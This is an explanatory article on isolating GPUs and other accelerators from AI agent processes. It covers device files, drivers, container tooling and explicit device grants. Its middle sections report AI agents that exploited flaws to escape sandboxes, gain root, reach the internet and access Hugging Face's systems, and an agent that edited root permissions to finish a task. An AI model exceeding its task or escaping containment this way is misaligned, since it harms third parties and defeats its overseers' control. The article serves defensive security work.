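# Isolating GPUs and other accelerators from AI agent processes

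## What a process can reach once it has an accelerator

An accelerator is a processor added to a computer for parallel work such as AI. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was first made for drawing images and now does much of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the neural processing units (NPUs) in many phones and laptops are also accelerators. All of them rely on a program on the computer's main processor, the CPU, to prepare the data, start the computation and collect the result.

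An AI agent is a model connected to tools, often including a shell where it writes and runs its own code. An agent process is a running program whose actions or code such a model chooses. Operators usually keep agent processes in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to protect the rest of the machine and the network. A GPU complicates sandboxing because the process using it sends requests to large, privileged software on the host computer, directs hardware that can read and write the host's memory, relies on firmware inside the device, and often shares the device with other people's work.

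Most published research on these paths concerns NVIDIA GPUs, and the computation traced below runs on one. Other makers' accelerators have a broadly similar chain of library, driver, device and host memory, but they differ in details that can affect security.

### Root, containers and virtual machines

In Linux, the kernel is the part of the operating system that controls memory, processes and devices. It lets the administrator account, root, do almost anything, so a careful operator runs an agent as an ordinary user without root access.

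A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Linux restricts containers with namespaces, which hide other processes, file systems and networks; control groups, which cap processor time and memory; and seccomp, a filter that can block selected system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel. Containers share the host's kernel, so an attacker with a working kernel exploit may be able to escape the container and take control of the host.

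A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, called the guest kernel. The hypervisor, which is software on the host, separates the VM from the physical machine with help from the CPU. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. A microVM is a VM with only a few features.

An operator has to make a GPU available to a container or VM, and the method determines which parts of the path below are inside the sandbox and which are on the host.

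### One computation, from program to host memory

Suppose an agent writes a short Python program to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. In 32-bit numbers, the two matrices and their product each take up 64 megabytes. The program calls a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the libraries of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. The libraries turn the multiplication into memory allocations, copies and the launch of a CUDA kernel, which is a function that runs on the GPU and is unrelated to the operating system's kernel.

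*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study of attacks on GPU memory, places application code at the lowest level of privilege. An ordinary application uses the GPU through libraries, but these libraries can't restrict a hostile application because they sit in the agent process's own memory and run with its permissions. Code that the agent writes can skip them and make requests to the driver directly.

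To reach the driver, the process opens device files, which are entries in the file system, such as /dev/nvidia0, that represent hardware. The host's kernel then makes the first check that an agent cannot bypass simply by writing its own code. It compares the process's user and groups with the file's permissions, and for a container it also consults a list of devices that the container may use. If the process passes, it receives a file descriptor, an open handle that it uses for all later requests. The kernel does not check the file's permissions again for each request, so a process can keep using the handle after losing permission to open the file. The check also does not limit what a process may ask the driver to do.

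The kernel driver, the privileged host software that controls the accelerator and separates its users, determines what the process may ask for. According to Lin and colleagues, the driver allocates GPU memory, switches between processes, handles command submission and data transfer, and sets up the tables that keep one process's memory apart from another's. For the multiplication, it has to find 192 megabytes of GPU memory and map them for this process alone. All of this runs in the host's kernel mode, so an agent without root access is sending requests, which it can write itself, to code with full kernel powers. A flaw in how the driver handles one of those requests can give the agent the same powers.

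NVIDIA GPUs handle some of their own management on the card, using a small embedded processor called the GPU System Processor. Its firmware (software that runs on the device) initialises the GPU, manages its resources and configures it. The host's kernel does not supervise the instructions this processor executes, so separation at this step depends on the firmware being genuine and free of exploitable errors. Modern GPUs also lack the graded privilege levels of a CPU, so Lin and colleagues define a party as privileged on a GPU if it can do what the kernel driver can, such as read and write any GPU memory or issue control commands. By that definition, a process can become privileged on the GPU while still running as an ordinary user on the host.

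The CUDA kernel refers to its matrices by virtual addresses, which the GPU's memory management unit translates into physical addresses using the GPU page table. Each process has its own page table, which separates its memory from that of other GPU processes. The driver normally allocates memory in 2-megabyte pages, each with a 16-byte entry in the table. The three matrices in the example occupy 96 pages, so the separation of their 192 megabytes from other processes' memory depends on about 1.5 kilobytes of page table entries.

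Lin and colleagues describe the format of a page table entry for the smaller page sizes: a page number, a read-only flag, a privilege flag, and two bits that indicate whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's. A process that could edit its own entries could point them at any page on the card, or at host memory. NVIDIA keeps the tables in GPU memory, and Lin and colleagues broke the separation by flipping bits in them from an unprivileged program.

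The matrices began in host memory, and the product has to go back there. The GPU moves them by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes host memory without the CPU copying the data. In the example, it reads 128 megabytes and writes back 64. Programs can request such copies explicitly, but some happen without a request. Under NVIDIA's unified virtual memory, which gives the CPU and GPU a common set of addresses, the driver moves a page to the other processor's memory when that processor accesses it. When the allocations outgrow the GPU's memory, the driver moves the least recently used pages to host memory.

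The IOMMU is hardware that protects host memory by limiting which addresses a device can reach by DMA. Without it, a misdirected GPU could in principle read or overwrite anything in host memory. The host's kernel chooses which pages to open to the GPU, but these include memory that the driver uses to communicate with the card. Lin and colleagues obtained a root shell on the host, even with the IOMMU switched on, by corrupting driver data that the GPU had permission to write.

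The device file, the driver, the page tables and the IOMMU are not four independent barriers, because the driver sets up the page tables and requests the IOMMU mappings for its own buffers. If the driver runs in the host's kernel, an attacker who controls it can rewrite the page tables and use the kernel's privileges to remove the IOMMU's limits.

### Ways of sharing one GPU

GPUs are expensive, and a single program often leaves much of one idle, so operators have several ways to divide them. The table lists NVIDIA's terms for these methods.

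| Mode | What each user gets | What keeps users apart |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | The whole GPU, in turns with other processes | The kernel driver and a separate GPU page table for each process |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Some of the GPU's capacity, at the same moment as other processes, through NVIDIA software that lets them run together | GPU page tables, while caches and memory bandwidth stay common to all |
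| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | A hardware partition with its own compute units and its own portion of memory, on certain models | The partitioning hardware, which the driver configures |
| Virtual GPU (vGPU) | A device that appears to belong to one VM, backed by part of a physical GPU | NVIDIA's software on the host, together with the hypervisor |
| Passthrough | A whole physical device for one VM, whose own kernel runs the driver | The hypervisor and the IOMMU |

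Time-slicing needs no special setup, so two CUDA programs on one workstation will take turns on its GPU. This matters for agents on personal computers, because on a typical laptop or desktop the GPU an agent might use also draws the user's screen. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands on the user's own machine with limits on file and network access.

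For an untrusted process, the main difference between the modes is where the driver runs. Containers on an ordinary host all depend on one driver in the host's kernel, whether they divide the GPU by time-slicing, MPS or MIG. Passthrough moves the driver into the VM, so an attacker who exploits a driver flaw gains control of the guest kernel but still has to defeat the hypervisor, the IOMMU or the device to get out of the VM. The drawbacks are that a possibly hostile kernel directly controls physical hardware and its firmware interfaces, and that nobody outside the VM can use the GPU while it is assigned there.

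### Why agents get accelerators, and when an endpoint will do

An agent that tunes GPU code has to run it, because speed depends on how the code uses a particular chip's caches, memory and schedulers, and can't be reliably predicted from the source. Training a model also requires an accelerator, except at the smallest scale. Running a model locally makes sense when the data must not leave the machine or when the agent needs to examine or alter the model's internals.

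OpenAI has described an internal evaluation in which an agent worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent devised a new schedule, PowerCool, for reducing the learning rate, which is the size of the adjustments that training makes to a model. OpenAI also presents the evaluation as an example of a model that kept trying when it hit the limits of its sandbox, including by looking for ways to act outside it, whereas earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

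Many agents need much less access than this. If the task only requires answers from an existing model, the operator can run that model on a server and give the agent a network endpoint, an address where it sends requests and receives outputs. The server process runs code that the operator chose and opens the device file itself, so the agent process never holds a handle to the driver.

This kind of endpoint cannot replace a GPU for tuning or training, because the agent's own code has to run on the device. A job queue that runs agent-written code on a remote GPU does not remove the problem either, because untrusted code still runs on the hardware. The queue does move that code to another machine, which helps if the machine holds nothing valuable and has no other users.

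The server behind an endpoint also has to process whatever an agent sends it, and may have flaws of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service the company had provided so that they would not need direct access.

### Why operators treat agent code as untrusted

A person who writes a program usually knows what it is for. When an agent writes one, there are two reasons to doubt that its purpose is known, even if the operator is honest and the model usually behaves well.

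An outsider may be steering an agent through prompt injection, which hides instructions in an email, web page or file so that a model that reads them does something it should not. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models in this way, and GPT-Red found a class of attack that the company's team had never seen. A coding agent reads documentation, error messages and other people's repositories, and any of them could contain text that influences the code it runs on a GPU.

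The agent may also exceed its task with no outsider involved, and the July incident is the best-documented case. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, in sandboxes without direct internet access. A server running JFrog's Artifactory supplied the agents with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents left one another notes on this server and, from 8 July, exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the public internet. On 9 July two agents separately gained root access in the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox, by means that OpenAI does not explain.

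The agents were looking for solutions to their evaluation tasks and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, might have them. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained root on at least one production node and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents adapted a published exploit for a recent Linux kernel flaw to the machine they were running on, broke out of an Artifactory container and gained root on the host.

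The flaws that OpenAI named were in Artifactory, the Linux kernel and Hugging Face's systems, not in a GPU or its driver. But a GPU driver runs with the same privileges as the kernel that the agents attacked on 19 July, and an agent with a GPU can send requests to the driver. A known but unpatched driver flaw would have given the agents a similar opportunity.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes their behavior to persistence, messages from other agents and tasks that may have had no solution. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes.

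The incident may not generalize to every coding assistant, because the evaluation task was to produce exploits, the safeguards in OpenAI's products were off, and the model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype trained for persistence. In a later test, OpenAI found that the software and instructions surrounding ChatGPT can reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a lower rate of attempts does not limit what an agent can reach when it makes one, and an operator running thousands of agents should still expect some attempts.

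OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger sandboxes for workloads that execute "model-generated or otherwise untrusted code", and for software that model outputs could compromise. A driver that handles requests from agent-written code seems to fit the second category. The technical report specifies sandboxes based on virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code.

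A VM is a better boundary than a container, but it is not enough on its own. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) concluded that defenders can no longer assume an ordinary VM will hold a sufficiently advanced agent. OpenAI's revised design, published in October 2026 as *Securing our frontier model training environment*, runs each workload in a restricted container inside a lightweight VM, with firewalls around the physical server, according to AppSo's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of its strongest agents attack the boundaries. Some of them combined software flaws to escape the lightweight VMs and run code on the hosts, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026). Those agents had been told to find weaknesses, and some had source code to help them. A model in a training exercise,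 with no such instructions, reached the internet on 20 September through a misconfigured name service.

An agent can exceed its task without exploiting a flaw. OpenAI reports that during one training run, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a local test site, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings and found that its browser was running with root privileges. It used the browser to overwrite the file that controls who may act as root, gave itself that power and changed the time. Agents also needed no exploit to leave the notes on the package server in May, because they used the shared credentials that OpenAI had issued to them for downloading software.

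## Explicit assignment compared with access by default

An operator can give an agent access to a GPU without deciding to. On many Linux machines, any program can open the GPU, so an agent process can use it as soon as it starts.

Under explicit assignment, no process can use an accelerator unless a device grant allows it. A device grant is a recorded decision that one named process, container or virtual machine may use one named device for a stated time. It must also specify which operations are allowed, because running computations on a GPU and dividing it into partitions are separate powers. For example, a complete grant might allow the container tune-17 to run computations on the GPU with a particular identifier until 18:00 or until the container exits, whichever comes first, and forbid it to repartition that GPU.

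A process has default access when file modes, group membership or runtime settings allow it, without anyone having made a decision about that process. For example, a developer who belongs to a group with GPU access might start a coding agent from a terminal. On Linux, a new process inherits the user and groups of the process that started it, so the agent can use the GPU too, even though nobody considered the agent when an administrator added the developer to the group or at any time since.

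A scheduler chooses which job runs on which device, and when, but it normally does not check whether the requester was entitled to ask. A customer request in Red Hat's issue tracker describes this problem in Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many machines. Workloads in every namespace (a division of a cluster, used to separate teams) were claiming GPUs even when they did not need them, and the customer wanted a way to refuse GPUs to particular namespaces. The scheduler was working as designed, but it had no rule about who could request a GPU.

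A quota limits how much of a device a process may use. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its Container Toolkit, the software that makes GPUs available inside containers, version 1.20.1 can cap the GPU memory that a container's CUDA programs use. A container with a cap of one gigabyte can still open the device file and send requests to the driver. A quota is equivalent to denying access only if it is zero and the container has no other route to the device.

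### How a process gets a GPU without a decision

NVIDIA's Linux driver has long given every account on a machine read and write access to its device files by default. NVIDIA's *Chapter 4. Frequently Asked Questions*, from the README of an early driver, lists the defaults as owner root, group root and mode 0666, which grants this access. Three driver parameters change these settings. In *Devices permission reset*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user's listing shows mode 0666 on all seven NVIDIA device files of a machine with three GPUs. To restrict access to root, the user manually changed the GPU files to 0660, which limits access to the owner and group. The mode returned to 0666 after a reboot or a run of nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's status tool.

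Deleting the device files may not help either. NVIDIA installs a helper, nvidia-modprobe, that runs as root no matter who starts it and creates the files for programs that lack the privilege to create them. This is why an ordinary CUDA program works on a fresh machine, and an agent process on the host could presumably restore the files the same way.

Some distributions are stricter. Gentoo's driver configuration, *NVIDIA drivers options*, sets mode 0660 and assigns the device files to the video group. It warns administrators to add only trusted users, who "may be able to crash, compromise, or irreparably damage the machine". On AMD and Intel systems, a group named render often serves the same purpose. These groups do little to restrict an agent that runs under a trusted user's account, because the agent has that user's group membership. Desktop systems sometimes also give device access to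 whoever has logged in at the machine. The rules in openSUSE's *File 60-nvidia.rules of Package nvidia-driver-G06* include the tag uaccess, which makes the login manager add that person to a device's access list.

Containers are safer by default, because a runtime such as Docker normally gives a new container only a few harmless devices. Docker's --privileged option gives the container every device on the host, along with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a broad administrative privilege. According to NVIDIA's *Device Nodes and Capabilities*, a process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN implicitly has every permission in the driver's own capability system, including permission to create and destroy GPU partitions.

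Other container software exposes GPUs by default. Apptainer makes all host devices available in the container, according to its *GPU and other Device Support*. Its --contain option limits which devices are available, but adding --nv for GPU support restores every NVIDIA device on the host. Since v0.22, Docker's build tool, Buildx, has added a GPU request to each new container builder if the host has GPU drivers. Docker's *Container Device Interface (CDI)* compares the effect to requesting all GPUs. A team that lets an agent build images may therefore have a builder with GPU access that no one on the team requested.

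The easiest route to GPU access to overlook is an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives when it starts. NVIDIA's container runtime reads NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES to decide which GPUs a new container gets. NVIDIA's *Specialized Configurations with Docker* lists the possible values. Numbers or identifiers select particular GPUs, "all" selects every GPU, and "none" provides driver features but no GPU. If the value is "void", empty or unset, the container gets neither. NVIDIA's CUDA base images set the variable to "all", and anyone writing a Dockerfile, the recipe for an image, can set it in one line. If this runtime is in use and acts on the variable, whoever builds the image can therefore choose the GPUs without the person who starts the container mentioning them. Docker's --gpus option sets the same variable. In Docker's source code, as reproduced in Debian's *devices_nvidia_linux.go*,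 a request for all GPUs sets it to "all" and a request for zero sets it to "void".

The README for version 0.14.0 of NVIDIA's Kubernetes device plugin warns that a container from an NVIDIA image receives all the machine's GPUs if its owner requests none. A user in a Kubeflow discussion objected that any cluster user could exploit this simply by setting the NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES variable. Anyscale, which sells a platform for running AI workloads, tells customers who find too many GPUs visible in their containers to look for the variable in their Dockerfiles. Even an image that set the variable to "none" could get every GPU until version 1.18.2 of NVIDIA's toolkit fixed the bug. Version 1.20.1 fixed a similar fault on WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows.

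NVIDIA has since narrowed the route by changing the default method in version 25.10.0 of its GPU Operator, a package for managing GPUs on Kubernetes. NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support* recommends the variable only for management containers, such as monitoring software, which need every GPU. The specifications for those containers must now also include a line selecting the nvidia runtime. Someone who can write specifications can presumably still add that line unless the cluster's rules forbid it.

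An optional plugin for the same package drops the extra line and lets a container in any namespace name one GPU by its identifier in an annotation, a note attached to the specification. By default, the plugin accepts requests for all GPUs only from the namespace where the operator is installed. Bottlerocket's *nvidia-container-runtime* documents a safer default in Amazon's container operating system, which ignores the variable for unprivileged containers.

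### Who decides and who enforces

**File ownership and access lists.** An administrator controls who can open a device file by setting its owner, group and mode, or by adding an account to its access list. The host's kernel enforces these permissions when a program opens the file. To grant a device to the agent and not to its user, the operator has to run the agent under its own account, keep that account out of the video and render groups, and add it to the access list of one GPU's file. This works only if NVIDIA's tools don't change the file's mode and the driver respects the permissions. According to Aqua Security's entry for CVE-2021-1056, NVIDIA's kernel driver did not completely honour file permissions for isolation between GPUs. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 460.32.03 and in updates to two older branches.

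**The cgroup device filter.** Control groups let the kernel treat some of a user's processes differently from the rest. The Linux kernel's *Device Whitelist Controller* describes the original version, in which each group has a list of rules. A rule gives a device type, a major and a minor number, and the permitted operations: reading, writing, and creating a device file. In the forum user's listing, /dev/nvidia0 has the numbers 195 and 0, so the rule "c 195:0 rw" lets a process use the first GPU but not create device files. The rule applies to the device numbers, so renaming or copying the file makes no difference.

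The top-level group starts with access to everything, and a new group copies its parent's access. No group can have more access than its parent. If an administrator denies a device to a parent, the kernel also removes it from all the children, but a new permission for the parent does not pass to them. The newer version of control groups replaces the list with a small program that the kernel runs whenever a process tries to access a device. According to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_DEVICE*, the attempt fails with a permission error if the program returns zero. In both versions, the administrator or container runtime sets the rules and the kernel enforces them. Neither version helps an agent's operator who never sets a rule. A device handle that is already open can also remain usable after the filter stops allowing access.

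A GPU container usually needs libraries and set-up commands as well as device files. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Container Device Interface Specification* defines a file in which the maker of a device lists all of these under a name, such as nvidia.com/gpu=0. A user requests the device by that name when starting a container, and the runtime adds the listed files, libraries and filter rules to the container's configuration. If no such device exists, the runtime should report an error. Anyone allowed to start containers can choose which devices they get, the runtime applies that choice, and the kernel enforces the filter.

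CDI does not itself restrict who can request which device, and NVIDIA's CDI files include an entry for all GPUs. A CDI file can also list extra groups for the container's process to join, which can bypass a group restriction. Since version 1.19.0, NVIDIA's toolkit has let a container run as a user without explicit access to the device file, without the groups being specified by hand. An administrator who relies on the video group to keep people away from a GPU should check whether those people can also start containers.

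**Kubernetes device plugins.** Kubernetes' *Device Plugins* describes a service, normally from the hardware maker, that reports a machine's devices to the kubelet, the Kubernetes program on that machine. A user requests a number of devices for a workload, such as one nvidia.com/gpu. The scheduler finds a machine with enough of them, the kubelet picks the device, and the plugin replies with the device files, settings or CDI names that the container needs. The runtime and kernel then give the container access to the device. Users can request only whole devices, and two containers cannot share one. The user has to trust Kubernetes to choose the GPU, and the request ends only when the container does.

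**Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA)** is the closest of these mechanisms to a device grant, and has been stable since Kubernetes v1.35. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Resource Allocation* explains that an administrator or driver defines classes of device, and a workload's author writes a claim against a class, with conditions if needed. Kubernetes' *Request full GPUs* shows conditions for a particular GPU model or memory size. The scheduler then allocates a matching device and records in the claim which pods (groups of one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together) may use it. Kubernetes deletes a claim generated from a template when its pod ends.

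Such a claim specifies a subject and a device, and it eventually ends but has no deadline. A separate setting, admin access, gives the holder access to devices that other workloads are already using. Only users with permission to create claims in specially labelled namespaces can turn it on. The administrator controls access through these classes and permissions, the scheduler picks the device, and the runtime and kernel enforce the result. The allocation record can still fail to match the hardware. In *Should simultaneous allocation of a GPU and its MIG partitions be allowed*, a user reports that Kubernetes assigned a GPU's partitions to some pods and the whole GPU to another.

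**MIG capability files.** When an operator divides a GPU with MIG, extra files under /dev/nvidia-caps control which processes may use each partition. A process needs access to the file for the partition, which NVIDIA calls a GPU instance, and the file for a compute instance inside it. Another file, which only root can read by default, gives the right to create and destroy partitions. The administrator decides which processes may access these files, the kernel's filter enforces that decision, and the driver blocks an operation if the process lacks the files it requires. The process must also open the device file for the whole GPU, so the filter on that file cannot confine the process to its partition.

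### Which files the vendors use

Some device files represent a single accelerator, while others give access to the driver's shared control interface. An operator who grants access to one accelerator usually also has to grant access to the control files, which are the same for everyone on the machine.

| Vendor | File for each device | Control files shared by all users of the driver |
|---|---|---|
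| NVIDIA | /dev/nvidia0, /dev/nvidia1 and so on | /dev/nvidiactl, /dev/nvidia-uvm |
| AMD | Entries in /dev/dri, such as renderD128 | /dev/kfd |
| Intel GPU | /dev/dri/card1, /dev/dri/renderD129 and so on | None for ordinary computation |
| AWS Neuron | /dev/neuron0, /dev/neuron1 and so on | None for ordinary computation |
| Google TPU | /dev/accel0 and so on, or numbered files in /dev/vfio on newer chips | /dev/vfio/vfio on newer chips |

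The device file names for AWS and Google accelerators vary with the chip and driver version, so an operator should check them on the machine. Intel's *Container Device Interface (CDI) Usage Guide* lists both a card file and a render file for each GPU, so a rule that covers only one either leaves the other open or breaks the program.

AMD's *Running ROCm Docker containers* describes /dev/kfd as the main compute interface for all GPUs. Its basic example gives the container the whole /dev/dri directory, and therefore access to every AMD GPU on the host. The example also turns off Docker's system-call filter, a step that AMD marks as optional. Someone who copies the command into an agent's sandbox also removes a protection unrelated to GPU selection.

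File permissions cannot fully isolate agents that share a control file. Two agents with different NVIDIA GPUs both hold handles to /dev/nvidiactl, so the driver alone has to keep each agent to its own GPU.

### What OpenShell's GPU option grants

OpenShell is NVIDIA's open-source sandbox for AI agents, and its --gpu option gives the sandbox access to a GPU. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to give a sandboxed agent GPU access* (2026), a promotional page from March, emphasises that the other restrictions stay on. The agent remains an unprivileged user, can reach only listed parts of the file system, and connects to the network through a proxy that applies the operator's rules. NVIDIA calls the option "GPU passthrough", but when the sandbox is a container, the driver stays in the host's kernel. NVIDIA also claims that an agent cannot gain privileges through the GPU device. That claim is too strong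 for a container, because Lin and colleagues obtained a root shell from an unprivileged GPU program.

When OpenShell's developers wrote GitHub issue 1444, a roadmap for GPU support, the --gpu option on Docker and Podman (two common programs for running containers) still selected the CDI entry for all GPUs. A developer who typed --gpu on an eight-GPU server therefore gave the agent all eight. The developers' stated aim was "one suitable GPU, not all GPUs". NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox supports shared GPU infrastructure for multiple developers* (2026), another promotional page, recommends OpenShell for teams whose members each create GPU sandboxes on one server. With the old default, each member's agent could have opened the GPUs that the others were using.

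Under the roadmap, Docker and Podman should select one GPU through CDI, Kubernetes should request one and leave the choice to its scheduler, and a virtual machine should receive one from the list of available GPUs. OpenShell counts a GPU as free unless it has already assigned that GPU in a conflicting way. It does not check whether programs outside OpenShell are using the GPU, so one it counts as free may be busy with a training run.

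Later code changes follow this plan. An OpenShell pull request discussed in June 2026 makes Podman list the GPUs from the host's device files, but users must still choose all GPUs or none on WSL2, where a single file represents the graphics hardware. Another pull request makes --gpu mean one GPU, lets the user specify a larger number, and rejects zero. The count makes the request clearer, but a full device grant would also need an end time and a list of permitted operations.

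### One GPU on an eight-GPU server

Suppose an agent has to speed up a CUDA kernel on a server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, seven of which are running other people's jobs. The operator picks a GPU and starts the agent in an unprivileged container. The agent needs that GPU's device file, such as /dev/nvidia3, and very few of the other files on the machine.

| File | Should the agent be able to open it? | Reason |
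|---|---|---|
| /dev/nvidia3 | Yes | The GPU in the grant |
| /dev/nvidiactl and /dev/nvidia-uvm | Yes | CUDA programs need them for any GPU |
| /dev/nvidia0 to 2 and /dev/nvidia4 to 7 | No | Other people's jobs run there |
| /dev/nvidia-modeset and /dev/nvidia-uvm-tools | No | They serve displays and memory-tracing tools |
| /dev/nvidia-nvswitchctl | No | It controls the switches between GPUs |
| The MIG configuration file in /dev/nvidia-caps | No | It allows the holder to repartition GPUs |
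| /dev/dri | No | It offers a graphics route to the same hardware |
| Docker's control socket | No | The agent could use it to start a container with all eight GPUs |

In the older filter format, the rules for the first two GPU files are "c 195:3 rw" and "c 195:255 rw". The major number of /dev/nvidia-uvm can differ between machines, so the operator or runtime has to look it up rather than copy it from an example. The order in which nvidia-smi lists GPUs may also differ from the device file numbers, so an operator who sees "GPU 3" in nvidia-smi and grants access to /dev/nvidia3 may hand over a colleague's GPU. A grant should therefore name the GPU by its unique identifier, and the operator can find the matching file number in the driver's information under /proc.

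Hiding the other seven GPUs from the agent's programs is not enough. CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES, a variable that CUDA's libraries read, limits which GPUs a program sees, but the agent can change it or bypass the libraries. Visible GPUs can also differ from assigned ones. Until version 1.20.0 of NVIDIA's toolkit added a way to limit the list, graphics programs in a container could see host GPUs that the container had not received. A normal nvidia-smi listing does not test whether access is blocked, so the operator should run a small program inside the sandbox that tries to open each forbidden device file. Every attempt should fail.

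An agent tuning GPU code may need NVIDIA's profiler, which reads hardware counters in the GPU to help identify why code is slow. By default, the driver reserves these counters for administrators. Giving the agent's container CAP_SYS_ADMIN would allow access to them but would also let the agent repartition GPUs. A driver setting makes the counters available without that privilege, but to every user of the machine. An operator may do better to try ordinary timing first, since it needs neither the privilege nor the setting.

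### The argument for explicit assignment

The case for applying the rule to agents runs as follows.

1. An operator cannot rule out that an agent process will run hostile code.
2. A process with an accelerator can do harm that the same process could not do without one.
3. Many agent tasks need no accelerator, and many of the others need only one of those on the machine.
4. Default access takes no account of what a particular agent needs.
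5. So default access exposes the machine to harm that brings the task no benefit.
6. An operator can replace default access with device grants at an acceptable cost.
7. Therefore an agent process should have an accelerator only under a device grant.

OpenAI's July 2026 incident supports the first premise. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) makes a stronger assumption for agents on Kubernetes, which is that controls should hold even if an attacker directs everything the agent does. It recommends granting the minimum tools and permissions for each task rather than for each agent product, and this advice applies equally to devices. For example, a coding assistant may need a GPU to test a kernel but not to edit documentation.

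The second premise is true, but it supports less than it may seem to. An agent with no GPU cannot reach flaws in the driver. An agent with one GPU of eight cannot fill the memory of the other seven or slow down their jobs by ordinary means, but it can still attack the driver that all eight depend on. Explicit assignment therefore reduces risk most for agents that need no accelerator.

Nobody seems to have counted these agents. OpenShell's roadmap mentions "some agent workloads", such as writing CUDA kernels and fine-tuning models. OpenShell offers an endpoint for agents that only need a model's answers. The fourth premise is hard to dispute. Whoever set mode 0666 or wrote "all" into an image was trying to make GPU programs work and probably wasn't thinking about agents.

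Most of the disagreement is about wasted GPU time. A GPU assigned to one container sits idle whenever that container has nothing to run. In *Expected behavior with NVIDIA GPU Operator and time-slicing on server*, a user with four GPUs and several teams expects their applications to be idle between requests, so the user splits each GPU into ten shares, 40 in all. If each application held a whole GPU, only four could run at once. DRA can make waiting worse, because Kubernetes does not take a device from a running pod to serve a more important one. A tuning agent can also waste GPU time, since it may hold a GPU while it waits for a language model to write the next version of the code.

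However, a grant need not be exclusive. In the user's test, the user requested one of the 40 shares for a container and saw one GPU inside it instead of four, so the cluster combined sharing with a specific assignment. Sharing relies on the driver to keep the ten users separate. Where that is unacceptable, the operator can have the agent write code in a container without a GPU and run each test in a short-lived container that has one. This leaves the GPU free between tests. Starting a container adds a delay to each test, which matters little for a ten-minute benchmark but a good deal for a test that lasts a second.

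Explicit assignment is also less convenient. People expect a CUDA image to run without extra settings, and a researcher alone at a workstation would not want to approve every program that draws on the screen. Approval prompts would also do little good if the researcher learned to click through them. Giving the researcher's own session standing access, and running the agent in a separate account or container, avoids most of these problems. This takes some work to set up, and Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of overhead for the wider framework, so the claim that the burden is acceptable rests on judgement. The judgement is easy for an agent that needs no GPU, because the operator can start it in an unprivileged container, add no device, and make sure that the image cannot add one.

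## The driver as part of the security boundary

Even if the operator of the eight-GPU server gets every rule right, and the only GPU files the agent can open are /dev/nvidia3, /dev/nvidiactl and /dev/nvidia-uvm, the agent can still attack the host. All three files lead to code inside the host's kernel. A device grant controls who may send requests to that code, but it doesn't make the code handle hostile requests safely.

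Most of these requests are ioctls, system calls for operations that ordinary reading and writing do not cover. A program passes the kernel an open handle, a number that identifies the request and, usually, the address of a block of parameters in the program's own memory. The block can hold further addresses, so the driver may have to follow several to collect a single request. A hostile program can put any value in any field. If the driver fails to check a length, or uses memory after freeing it, the program may be able to read or alter the kernel's memory. The kernel also enforces the limits set by the agent's user account, container and device filter, so an attacker who can rewrite kernel memory can remove all of these limits.

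gVisor is a container sandbox developed at Google. Its design document for GPU support, gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), lists 14 types of ioctl that a minimal CUDA program sends to NVIDIA's main kernel module. The list looks short, but one of the 14 is a general control request whose parameter block contains a second command number, which makes it "essentially another level of ioctls". Another creates driver objects of many different classes. NVIDIA's unified memory has its own kernel module with its own requests. GPU drivers are also very large. Metzger, Markettos and colleagues (2025), in *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments*, mention one in Linux with more than three million lines of code.

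### Flaws in libraries, drivers and container tools

A hostile agent gains nothing by exploiting CUDA's libraries, because they run with the agent's own permissions. Library flaws matter more in a model server that the agent reaches through an endpoint, where a malformed request might give it control of a process that holds the device handle it lacks.

A flaw in the kernel driver, by contrast, exposes the host. In May 2026, NVIDIA fixed flaws in its drivers and in two model-serving packages. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory to sites that pool computers for research, describes the Linux driver flaws as the most relevant to shared GPU machines.

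The tools that put a GPU into a container are a separate risk. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit runs with root privileges on the host while it prepares a container from an image that somebody else may have built. Two of its flaws, listed in the public CVE catalogue, had severity scores of 9.0 out of 10. CVE-2024-0132 could give a malicious image access to the host's file system, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.16.2. CVE-2025-23266 could let an attacker run code with elevated privileges, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8.

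To exploit either toolkit flaw, an attacker needs influence over the image or the container's settings. An agent that can build images and have them started with a GPU has that influence, even if it never sends the driver a hostile ioctl, while an agent confined to an image the operator built does not. Operators have to update the toolkit and the driver separately, because updating one does not fix the other.

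### NVIDIA's driver bulletins

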